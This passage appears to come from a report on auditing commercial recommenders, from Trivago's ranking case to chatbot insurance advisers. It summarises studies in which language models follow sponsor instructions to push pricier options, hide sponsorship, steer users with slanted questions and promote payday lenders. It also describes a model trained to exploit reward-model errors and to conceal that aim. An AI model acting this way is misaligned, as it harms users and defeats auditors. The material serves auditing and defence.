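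Parkes looked for evidence of this in 85 listings from three days in 2019 where the highlighted offer was at least 1% more expensive than the cheapest one displayed. He compared the two offers on free cancellation, bed size, free Wi-Fi, payment at the hotel and free breakfast. They differed in some way in 87% of the listings, and the statistically significant differences favoured the highlighted offer.

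The judge was not persuaded, for several reasons:

- Neither expert knew how booking sites decided what to bid, so nobody could say what information a bid contained.
- Parkes did not put a value on the features. A free breakfast doesn't justify a $40 difference in price if the user would pay $15 for it.
- He compared the highlighted offer only with offers on display, and so left out any that the minimum payment had removed.

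Mr Smith, an economist called by Trivago, used theory to support the argument. But he also said that a bid depends on the profit from each booking and the hope of repeat custom, as well as on the share of clicks that lead to bookings. Suppose one site turns 4% of clicks into bookings and earns $20 on each, so a click is worth 80 cents to it. Another turns only 3% into bookings but earns $40 on each, so a click is worth $1.20. The second site can bid more even though its offer is less attractive. Smith had not checked any actual bids against quality, and the judge gave this part of his report very little weight.

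The argument failed even with the priority modifier taken into account. The modifier depended heavily on a score for the booking site's landing page, and neither expert had been able to analyse how Trivago calculated that score. Trivago called none of its staff to explain it. Even if the score worked as Trivago had described, it measured the quality of a web page, which has little to do with the quality of a hotel room.

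An insurance broker could make the same claim about commissions. To support it, the broker would need evidence, such as claims paid, networks and complaints, that plans with higher commissions are better for users by enough to outweigh any extra cost.

### The appeal and the penalty

Trivago appealed, arguing that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it examined only the algorithm's results, not how it worked. Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal in November 2020. They held in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020) that Trivago had given no good reason why a court could not draw conclusions about an algorithm from its results. They also noted that Trivago had not given its own expert all the information he needed to analyse the algorithm fully.

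In SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court* (2020), the lawyer Peter Leonard observed that the trial judge had relied mainly on the algorithm's results rather than on analysis of its code, although both experts had confidential access to it. A promise such as "best price" is a claim about what users will get, so it is easier to compare with results than with code.

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million and banned it from repeating the misleading claim for five years. By then the two sides had agreed on figures from Trivago's logs. Users had clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and about 57 million of those clicks were on highlighted offers that were not the cheapest. Trivago earned at least A$53 million more from these 57 million clicks than it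 would have from clicks on the cheapest offers. Users paid an estimated A$37 million more for their rooms, or about A$30 million after allowing for cancelled bookings.

Where Trivago had data, about 3% of clicks led to a booking. Applying that rate to these totals suggests that a booking made through a more expensive offer cost the user about A$23 more before cancellations, while the clicks behind it brought Trivago about A$33 more. A recommender would favour the more expensive offer on these terms only if its commission weight were at least 0.7. The estimate is rough, partly because some of the more expensive offers may have included features that users valued.

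### Why behaviour rarely reveals a single objective

The Trivago experts disagreed about the importance of inputs they could see. Inferring an objective from behaviour alone is harder. Computer scientists study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. They represent an agent's objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible action or outcome, and try to recover that function from the agent's behaviour.

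In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is at least as good as any other. The set normally contains many functions, and it always includes the one that gives zero to everything, since that function makes all behaviours equally good.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every score in a recommender, or adding 100 to each, leaves the ranking unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses when the ambiguity matters. It treats each kind of data as the output of a reward function. If two reward functions would produce identical data, no amount of that data can tell them apart. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that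 fits the data leads to the same answer.

In the invented menu of three plans, recommending Plan C to the user with a 20% chance of an ill year fits either strong risk aversion or a commission weight above 1.47. An auditor who only wants to know the user's regret on expected cost doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the regret is $440 either way. The explanation does matter for deciding whether a web-broker broke the rule against ranking plans by compensation, and for predicting what the site will recommend after insurers change their commissions.

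The problem gets worse if the agent might be making mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann separate an agent's goal from its planner, the process that turns the goal into actions. They show that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour. A recommendation of Plan C could come from software that looks for the lowest-cost plan but miscalculates, or from software that correctly picks the plan with the highest commission.

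The researchers argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. For any pair of goal and planner that fits the behaviour, the opposite goal fits equally well when combined with a planner that works against whatever goal it receives, and this second pair is about as simple. Some very simple pairs also fit but explain nothing, such as one whose planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help either.

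Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the goal or the planner that they cannot get from the behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For example, an auditor might assume that a company with competent programmers would have noticed a mistake that cost it money every day for three years.

Access to the code removes much of this difficulty for the software, because the tester can read the planner instead of inferring how it works. The difficulty remains for the people who chose the weights and filters. In the penalty case, the judge found that Trivago had designed its algorithm intentionally, in the sense that the design was not accidental. He could not reach a conclusion about senior management's part in misleading users, and he doubted that the evidence was enough to establish the company's state of mind.

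### The equal-commission test

An experimenter who can change an agent's surroundings learns more than one who only watches. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies the case where the experimenter chooses a series of environments and keeps only the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour in all of them. If the choice of environments is limited, the experimenter tries to pick the few that rule out the most reward functions. A tester with a copy of the recommender's software can set commissions to any value, and is not limited, as an outside tester is, to those that insurers happen to pay.

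The most useful change is to make all commissions equal and rerun the recommender on the same users. If it chose Plan C for the commission, it will switch to Plan B, but if it chose Plan C for its low cost in an ill year, it will still choose it. The table applies this test to four versions of the software for the user with a 20% chance of an ill year. In the last column, Plan B pays a $400 commission and Plan C pays $100.

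| Risk aversion (*a*) and commission weight (*w*) | Real commissions | Equal commissions | B's and C's commissions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.002, *w* = 0 | Plan C | Plan C | Plan C |
| *a* = 0, *w* = 2 | Plan C | Plan B | Plan B |
| *a* = 0.0005, *w* = 1 | Plan C | Plan B | Plan B |
| *a* = 0.002, *w* = 2 | Plan C | Plan C | Plan B |

The four versions look identical when tested with real commissions. Setting the commissions equal reveals that commission affects the second and third. The third would pick Plan B if either *a* or *w* were zero, so neither influence alone would be enough to produce its recommendation. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of that recommendation was due to commission, but the tester can say that the user would have got Plan B without it.

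The fourth version passes the equal-commission test for this user, because someone who dislikes risk that much is best off with Plan C anyway. Swapping the commissions reveals the weight placed on them. Testing many different users would probably reveal it too, since two plans will be nearly tied for some of them.

To measure the weight, the tester can raise only Plan C's commission until the recommendation changes. Suppose all three commissions start at $100, and the software recommends Plan B to this user until Plan C's commission passes $980. If the software ignores risk, the extra $880 in commission has offset Plan C being $440 worse than Plan B, so the weight is 0.5. But if *a* were 0.0005, Plan C would be only $241 worse, and a weight of about 0.27 would give the same switching point.

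A tester can find out which weight the software uses by making up a second user who is certain to have a healthy year. This user faces no risk, so *a* has no effect on their recommendation. Plan A is the cheapest for them, at $1,200 less than Plan C. If the weight is 0.5, the software will switch them to Plan C at a commission of $2,500. If the weight is 0.27, the switch will take a commission of about $4,500, which the tester can enter even though no insurer would pay that much.

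The test can go wrong in several ways. If a filter requires a minimum payment, setting every commission to zero would empty the catalogue, so the common value has to meet that minimum. Past payments can also affect recommendations through other inputs. Trivago's software, for example, predicted how likely users were to click on each offer. If such predictions are based on past clicks, they will partly reflect which offers past payments had made prominent. Software trained on commissioned agents' sales has the same problem, because equalising current commissions won't remove what it learned from those sales. In these cases the tester needs to retrain the model on data from advisers who had no stake in the choice, or at least compare its recommendations with theirs.

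The test also assumes that sellers would offer the same options at the same prices if the ranking changed. But sellers respond to how a site ranks them, as in Parkes's apartments example. If Trivago had dropped payments from its score, booking sites might have competed harder on price, and users might have gained more than a rerun of old searches would suggest. If an insurer had been using high commissions to win customers for a good new plan, removing commissions from the score might help users less than the test suggests.

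### An order of work for an inside audit

The audit should begin with the score, because the rest of the audit depends on knowing what goes into it. The tester lists every input and weight and traces each input back to the raw data. An input called "quality" or "priority" needs particular attention because its name may not describe how it is calculated. The Trivago experts got as far as the priority modifier but could not fully work out the landing page score behind it. Bajanov began without some of the algorithm's weights and had to estimate them. The tester should get the complete code and settings for a stated date and check that they reproduce recommendations that real users received on that date.

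The tester should next list everything other than the score that can remove a plan or change its position. This includes minimum payments, switches for particular insurers or states, display rules, defaults, and overrides like the one GoHealth allegedly added to its call scoring. Many of these will be in settings files or databases that staff can edit without touching the code, so the tester needs a record of each change and who made it. For a sample of users, the software should then produce the full list of candidate plans, with the reason for each removal.

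The tester can now rerun the sample with payments equalised, first in the score alone and then with the payment-based filters switched off as well. For each run, they record how many users get a different plan and how much their regret changes. By comparing the two runs, they can tell whether the harm comes from the ranking or from the catalogue, which was not possible with the Trivago data. Most people will find "8% of users get a different plan and save an average of $300 each" easier to judge than "commission has an importance of 40%".

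The reruns show what the software would do, so the tester also needs the logs of what it did. The tester can check each public claim against these logs. If the company says "We compare every plan", no filter should have removed a plan the user could have bought. If it promises the "best price", the top plan should have been the cheapest. On Trivago's site, about 93% of clicks went to the highlighted offer, so that was the right offer to check against the promise.

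Logs can also be incomplete. Trivago could not tell from its data which features each offer had included, or match every click to a booking. It also stored prices for up to four hours to keep the site fast, and a booking site might change a price in the meantime. A tester who compared the logs with current prices would mistake some of these delays for bias. A fair test uses the prices the software had when it ranked the offers.

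The last task is to find out how staff decide which version of the software to keep. Companies commonly run A/B tests, in which they show two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. The recommender can end up partly optimized for the measure used in that comparison, even if the measure appears nowhere in the code.

Suppose a recommender's score has no term for commission, and its staff test two levels of risk aversion. For the user with a 20% chance of an ill year, the version with *a* at 0.0005 recommends Plan B and earns $100 in commission, while the version with *a* at 0.002 recommends Plan C and earns $400. If staff keep whichever version earns more per visitor, they will launch the second. It will pass the equal-commission test because it recommends Plan C whatever commissions the plans pay. An inspector who read the code would find a cautious recommender,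 and its makers could truthfully say that it ignores commission.

The tester should ask for the company's records of its tests comparing versions of the recommender, including the measure that decided each test and the version that staff rejected, then calculate users' regret under both versions. A single decision proves little, since a more cautious score may suit the site's users. But if the version that earned more was also worse for users in 40 tests, and staff launched it in 37 of them, the company would be choosing its software for revenue, whatever the code contains.

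Trivago now holds monthly compliance meetings where its lawyers and the heads of various teams discuss planned changes to the algorithm and proposed A/B tests. The judge said the evidence about Trivago's compliance measures was not very detailed and left it unclear whether the measures were sufficient. People at such a meeting could catch the problem in the last example only if they saw how a change affected both revenue and users' costs.

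## Testing advisers built on language models

The Trivago experts could start from the score in the company's software, but a chatbot may not have one. It runs on a language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and there is no number in it that sets how much an insurer's commission counts. The operator steers the chatbot mainly through a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally cannot see. The operator can add "give priority to our partner insurers" to that prompt in a minute, without any programming.

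A tester may also have no catalogue to inspect. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a language model can generate its own list of brands in reply to a question, so the tester must work from the answers.

A chatbot can also influence a choice without misstating anything. It could describe all three plans in the invented menu correctly but give Plan C two enthusiastic paragraphs and Plan B one sentence with a warning attached. It could ask about large hospital bills and never about the user's monthly budget. The software also normally picks its words partly at random, so it may recommend Plan B to a user in the morning and Plan C to the same user in the afternoon.

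### Current use and advertising

In a survey of more than 1,000 adults by the online broker eHealth, 48% had used AI to help them review their insurance options, according to TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to shop for health plans* (2026). The consultancy Accenture reported in September 2026 that 62% of young health plan members use AI rather than a care navigator to choose a plan. Both companies sell services in this market, and neither figure measures how many people followed the advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that around half of respondents, in its own survey and in industry surveys, had used language models for personal finance.

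In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) collected the statements about advertising on the companies' official pages as of May 2026.

| Service | The company's account |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads may appear below answers for some users of the Free and Go versions, and do not influence the answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer; the whole conversation helps determine which ones |
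| Google AI Overviews | Ads may appear above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | Conversations may affect which ads people see across Meta's services; the pages disclose no paid placement in answers |
| Perplexity | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among the related products |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

OpenAI sells its ads by the view or by the click. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found ChatGPT keeps the ads below the answer and separate from it.

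These statements cover only the companies' own services. A broker that builds a plan adviser on one of the same models writes its own system prompt, and users can't infer what that prompt contains from the model company's promise about ads.

Paid content can also reach a chatbot through the outside tools it calls, for example to fetch insurance quotes. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly reachable servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. Only 9.3% of the ads they examined carried an explicit label, and the user sees that label only if the chatbot passes it on. Such ads are rare so far, but a tester should list every tool a plan adviser calls and find out who earns money from each tool's links.

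### Telling the model about a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of how models respond to a commercial instruction. The researchers gave 23 models the role of booking assistant for a travel site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. The user asked for help with a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored flight and a non-sponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsored airlines at random so that a preference for one brand could not explain the results.

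Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Richer travellers may care less about the price, but they would still gain nothing from paying double for a similar flight.

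To separate the possible influences, the researchers varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted this formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* − *β* × (extra price ÷ user's wealth) + *γ* × (commission in dollars)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. *α* measures the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, *β* its sensitivity to the user's cost and *γ* its sensitivity to the operator's income. Most models had a high *α* and responded to the user's cost, but their response to commission was inconsistent.

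Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report a later rerun with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. Most of that change occurred between $500, which would not pay for the sponsored flight, and $5,000.

A commission weight therefore describes these models poorly. They behave more as if every sponsored option earned the same bonus, whatever its commission. For a chatbot, the equivalent of equalising commissions is removing the instruction. A tester who equalised the commissions but left the instruction in place could find no change and wrongly clear the system.

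Instructing a model to serve the user does not reliably stop it from favoring sponsors. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it more than 90% of the time. In the rerun, the same kind of instruction cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. Wadi and Ma (2026) also varied whom a shopping agent works for, in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, and their title states the conclusion that the assigned role induces sponsorship bias. An operator's claim that its chatbot "works for you" therefore needs testing.

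In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor, and many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, so a tester who only checked facts would have passed every answer. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, and they left out the flight's price in about 21% of cases.

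The worst results came from a test in which the user was in financial trouble and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday lenders offer very expensive short-term loans. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended them, but each of the other nine models in this test did so at least 60% of the time.

### Asking for a comparison table

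Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and on the two OpenAI models from the original study that they could still access. They then added one short request to the user's message. The table shows the share of answers that recommended the sponsored flight.

| Addition to the user's message | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
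|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request works very well, but the table may not be the only reason. The request also gives the model a decision rule, which worked almost as well without a table. Choosing the "cheapest" option is sensible for flights with similar schedules, but for health plans, a chatbot might take it to mean the lowest premium and recommend Plan A. A better request would ask for each plan's premium and its total cost in a healthy year and in an ill one. Even that request cannot reveal a plan that the operator never gave to the model.

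The rerun also shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Both teams used another language model as a judge to classify many of the answers. On the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the judge. In an early attempt, Maier and colleagues allowed one judge too little text to finish its reasoning and measured a rate of 4.7%. In another, the judge was given the chatbot's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user, so the apparent rate of concealment was only 3%.

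### Does the persuasion work on people?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, for which the researchers published their predictions beforehand. The 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers, each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 235b.

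| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that lists sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

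Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The five models did not differ significantly. The labels and the warning did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book, which fits the earlier evidence that disclosure often protects people poorly.

The instruction to persuade had a large effect, while the chat format alone made little difference. Chatbots told to persuade wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others and added more caveats about the others, which may explain the effect. Conversations with more of those caveats were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book, but the experiment didn't control which tactics the chatbots used, so this link may not be causal.

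The experiment also measured whether participants ended up worse off. They could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, and the differences between groups were not significant. When participants learned which books had been sponsored and chose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people.

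That is a fair reading, but people's belief that a choice is good for them is weak evidence that it is. The choice between a book and a dollar measures what people believe the book is worth, and persuasion can change that belief. Someone convinced that Plan C suits them might well refuse $1 to switch to Plan B, and would still lose $440 a year on average. Books in the catalogue also cost between $3 and $10, so there was little money to lose. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect choices when instructed to, but it provides little evidence about how much harm this would do with an expensive contract.

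### Steering through the questions

A chatbot can steer users toward a plan by asking the wrong question, even if it follows their answers faithfully. Suppose it asks, "Which matters more to you, a small bill if you fall ill or a good mobile app?" Nearly everyone would choose the small bill, and the chatbot would recommend Plan C. Because the question leaves out the premium, users best served by Plan B would give the same honest answer as users best served by Plan C. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the transcript alone whether the advice was right.

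Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, used invented products and simulated shoppers to test whether the question a shopper is asked can steer the recommendation toward a sponsor's product. Each case had two products, each stronger than the other on one feature and equal on a third. One model, GPT-6 Sol, asked the shopper a single question about two of the features. In a separate session, the same model recommended a product without being told which one had a sponsor. In 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question. The rate was the same when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but was instructed to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the questioner was instructed to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's.

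That last instruction made 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off, by the scoring rule that Li had set in advance, and none better off. A judge model rated 20 of these cases and marked every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor choices. In a separate check, it marked the question as missing the real trade-off in all 20 cases. An audit that checks only whether the advice follows from the answers will therefore miss this kind of steering, and so will a test that changes commissions in the final recommender, which never received them.

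The products were simple variations on one template, and only an explicit instruction to mislead had any effect. The study shows that a chatbot can steer users through questions, but it provides no evidence that chatbots do this without being told to.

### Financial advice and newer models

None of these experiments used insurance plans, and most used models from 2025 or early 2026. GPT-6 Sol is newer, and the mild commercial instruction did not affect its questions enough to change any choice. But when it made the recommendations, it had no information about which product had a sponsor, so the result does not show that newer models would avoid favouring a sponsor if they had that information.

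The studies of financial advice mostly concern problems other than sponsorship. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), based on 77,014 replies, examines how models respond to a client's stated tolerance for risk. People often state different tolerances on different days, so an adviser that follows the answer closely can give the same person very different portfolios. On the invented menu, a user near the level of risk aversion where Plan C overtakes Plan B could get either plan depending on their mood. A tester has to hold the stated tolerance fixed to measure how much the chatbot's advice varies on its own, then change it slightly to see how much the advice changes in response.

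*AI Financial Advice* finds that the advice also varies with what users ask and with their gender, financial literacy and experience with AI. Testing a chatbot with profiles written by experts would therefore make it look better than it is for beginners.

A simulation in *The Point of No Return* (2026) comes closer to a commissioned plan adviser. Its system prompt tells the model to maximise its own commission from recommending investments. The researchers count a recommendation as deceptive only if the product has the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility on the menu. Such a recommendation is clearly bad for the client, so the label is hard to dispute. However, this definition would miss an adviser that sends users to Plan C, which costs more on average but protects them from large bills.

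### Bias from training

A model can acquire preferences in training, so deleting the system prompt does not guarantee neutral advice. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products. Each company's models ranked its products about 0.2 positions higher than the products' benchmark results justified. The bias is small and may be an unintended result of how the training text describes each company.

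Researchers have also planted objectives in language models to test whether auditors can discover them. In the best-known case, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on invented articles and memos describing 52 mistakes supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed mistake was giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit 47 of the 52.

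The model began to exploit the other five too, along with new ones described in a prompt. This distinguishes an objective from a collection of habits. A plan adviser that always favours one insurer may just have a habit, but one that switches to a different insurer when it is told that insurer now pays has learned something more general. According to Anthropic, which ran the experiment, the model at first readily disclosed its aim when asked, so the researchers trained it to conceal the aim.

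Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's internal files and a sample of its training data, and all three identified the objective by finding the invented documents. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) stresses that the success depended heavily on the training data. The fastest team used a technique for breaking the model's internal activity into recognisable features, but a simpler search of the data would have led to the same discovery.

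Four teams are too few to rank the methods. The false beliefs also appeared explicitly in the data, which made the search easier than it would be for a bias that came from thousands of ordinary sales conversations.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of this model for others to practise on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a larger test of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a human team, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

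With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the suspect model completed as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. Behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as self-promotion, were easy to find by chatting, so testers would probably notice an adviser that praises one insurer in most conversations. A preference that appears only with certain users would be harder to find.

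The investigator also did better on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than on models that had learned it from example conversations. A company that trained its plan adviser on transcripts from commissioned sales agents would be training it on example conversations, perhaps without meaning to plant a behaviour.

### What to test

Wu and Salvi and their colleagues wrote the commercial instructions themselves, so their results show how a model responds to such instructions but do not show that any company's chatbot contains them. Similarly, finding no problem in a model on its own does not show that a broker's product is free of problems, because the product adds a system prompt, a catalogue and outside tools. The tester therefore has to examine the product as users receive it.

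The following protocol needs no inside access:

1. Prepare matched profiles, a welfare measure and an independent list of plans, as for any test with made-up users. Write some profiles in the words of a person who knows little about insurance.
2. Run each profile in two ways. In one, the user states every relevant fact in the first message. In the other, the user says only "I need a health plan" and answers truthfully whatever the chatbot asks. If average regret is $60 in the first case and $190 in the second, incomplete questioning costs users $130.
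3. Start a new session for every run, with memory turned off, and repeat each profile at least 20 times. If Plan C appears in 30% of 20 runs, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. With 100 runs it is under 5. Repeats measure how unstable the advice is for one profile, but only more profiles can show how the chatbot treats users in general.
4. Paste in a menu of plans and swap the insurers' names while keeping the terms the same. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) uses such swaps to isolate the effect of a name, and controls for the order of the options. If the recommendation follows the name, lower the rival's premium until it changes. The reduction puts a price on the preference.
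5. Save the whole conversation. Record which plans the chatbot left out, which prices it omitted, and how many words and warnings it gave to each plan. Have two people check a sample of any labels that a judge model assigns, and show the judge only what the user saw.
6. At the end of each run, ask for a table of every plan's premium and its total cost in a healthy and an ill year, then ask for the recommendation again. If the answer often changes to a better plan, the chatbot had the information it needed and did not use it the first time.

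With inside access, the tester can find out where a bias comes from. They should obtain the full system prompt, the documents and tools that feed the model, and the history of changes to each. They should then run the same profiles with the real prompt, with its commercial lines removed, and with those lines changed to name a different insurer. Suppose that, for the user with a 20% chance of an ill year, the chatbot recommends Plan C in 50% of runs with the real prompt and 15% of runs without the commercial lines, and Plan B in the rest. The commercial lines then cost that user an average of $154 a year.

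| Result | Likely source | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Regret is high only when the chatbot has to ask for the facts | The questions | Compare the questions with and without the commercial lines |
| The bias disappears without the commercial lines | The system prompt | Find out who wrote them and when |
| The bias moves to whichever insurer the prompt names | A general tendency to favour sponsors | Try another model with the same prompt |
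| The bias remains without a system prompt or tools | The model's training | Search the training data, especially sales transcripts |
| The best plan never appears, even in the table | The catalogue or a tool | Inspect what the tool returned |

The tester should record the model's version and the date, and repeat the runs whenever the operator changes the model, the prompt or a tool. The model may also change under the same name. GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight less often in the rerun than in the original study, and Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI updated the model in between.

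## Measuring whether people who follow the advice are better off

Tests with made-up users show which plans a recommender suggests, but real users' outcomes depend on the plans they enrol in. In Washington, about 60% of the enrollees who used the exchange's tool chose a plan without a badge. Some users also misread good advice, for example by mistaking a predicted cost for a guaranteed one. Even excellent advice can make almost no difference if the people who receive it would have found a good plan anyway.

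An outcome test compares people who had access to the recommender with similar people who did not. Before the test starts, the evaluator decides who belongs in each group, which measure of welfare to use and how long to follow people. The safest way to form the groups is to assign access at random. The evaluator then compares everyone who was offered the recommender with everyone who wasn't, including people who never opened it. Comparing users with non-users would mix the effect of the software with whatever made people want to use it.

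### A trial with Medicare drug plans

Bundorf and colleagues ran such a trial in late 2016 with patients of the Palo Alto Medical Foundation, a large doctors' group in California. The participants could choose from 22 stand-alone drug plans, and chance put each person in one of three groups:

- 384 people got a reminder to review their cover, with links to public resources such as Medicare's own comparison site.
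- 391 people got a tool that imported their prescriptions from their medical records and showed each plan's predicted total cost and Medicare's star rating for quality.
- 410 people got the same tool with an "expert" score out of 100 for each plan. The tool marked the three plans with the highest scores as recommended.

Both versions of the tool listed plans in order of the score, so the order can't explain any difference between them.

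In the group that got only the reminder and links, 28% switched plans. Offering the tool with the score raised this by 8 percentage points. Offering it without the score raised it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. Switching reduced predicted yearly costs by an average of $112 per person in the reminder group, and by $94 more in the group with the score. The extra saving in the group without the score was about half as large and could also be due to chance.

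About 81% of the people offered the scored version used it. If the offer had no effect on the rest, the saving per user was $94 ÷ 0.81, or about $116.

In the reminder group, 39% of people were very satisfied with the process, and the share was 8 points higher in the group with the score. Three-quarters of the reminder group spent more than an hour choosing, and the score raised that share by 8 points too, so an operator that judged the tool by how quickly people finished would have counted it as a failure.

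The score combined the predicted cost and the star rating, both of which people could already see, so it added no facts about the plans. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that it changed how people valued those facts. They estimate that people who saw only the facts behaved as if an extra star were worth $740, and that the score lowered this value by $257. Satisfaction is therefore a risky measure of success, because the software may have influenced what its users wanted as well as what they chose.

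The researchers calculated savings from people's existing prescriptions, much as the tool did. This is a fair way to find out whether people acted on the advice, but an error in the cost calculation could lead the tool to recommend a bad plan and the researchers to count a saving for people who chose it.

### The people who used the tool

The researchers invited 29,451 patients, but only 1,185 (about 4%) joined, even though the area was wealthy and people there were used to technology. Those who joined were already unusually active shoppers. Even those who received only a reminder switched plans at nearly three times the national rate of about 10%.

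The trial also shows how misleading a comparison without random groups can be. Among people offered the scored version, those who used it were 27 percentage points more likely to switch plans than those who didn't. The tool caused only about 10 points of that difference, and the other 17 or so arose because the people who chose to log in were already more likely to switch.

The researchers used the trial's results to predict how each invited patient would have responded to the tool. They predicted that it would have increased switching by 3 to 4 percentage points more among patients who did not join than among those who did. The predicted effects were larger for older people, women, non-white people and those who rarely used their online medical records. These predictions are too imprecise to rule out that the tool affected everyone equally, but an operator should still report who uses its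 recommender as well as how much they save.

When people can't be assigned to groups at random, the comparison group should at least have shown interest in the service. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes a study of French workplace savings plans that compared more than 18,000 people who subscribed to a robo-adviser with 20,000 who looked at it and declined. Subscribers began to log in more often and adjust their portfolios more. This is a better comparison than one with all savers, but some people may have subscribed because they had just decided to watch their savings more closely. The researchers, Briere and Bianchi, were not entirely independent of the industry, since Briere works for the research institute of the asset manager Amundi.

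### Understanding the advice and not acting on it

*Report on Health Plan Choice Study* (Sydnor and Park, 2025) describes a trial with 2,718 employees of Wisconsin's public universities. Most could choose between a standard plan and a high-deductible plan. Past claims suggested that the high-deductible plan would be cheaper for nearly everyone, with average savings of $930 to $2,780 a year depending on health and family coverage. All the employees saw the plans' terms. Some also watched a video about the trade-offs, and others got both the video and charts of their likely costs.

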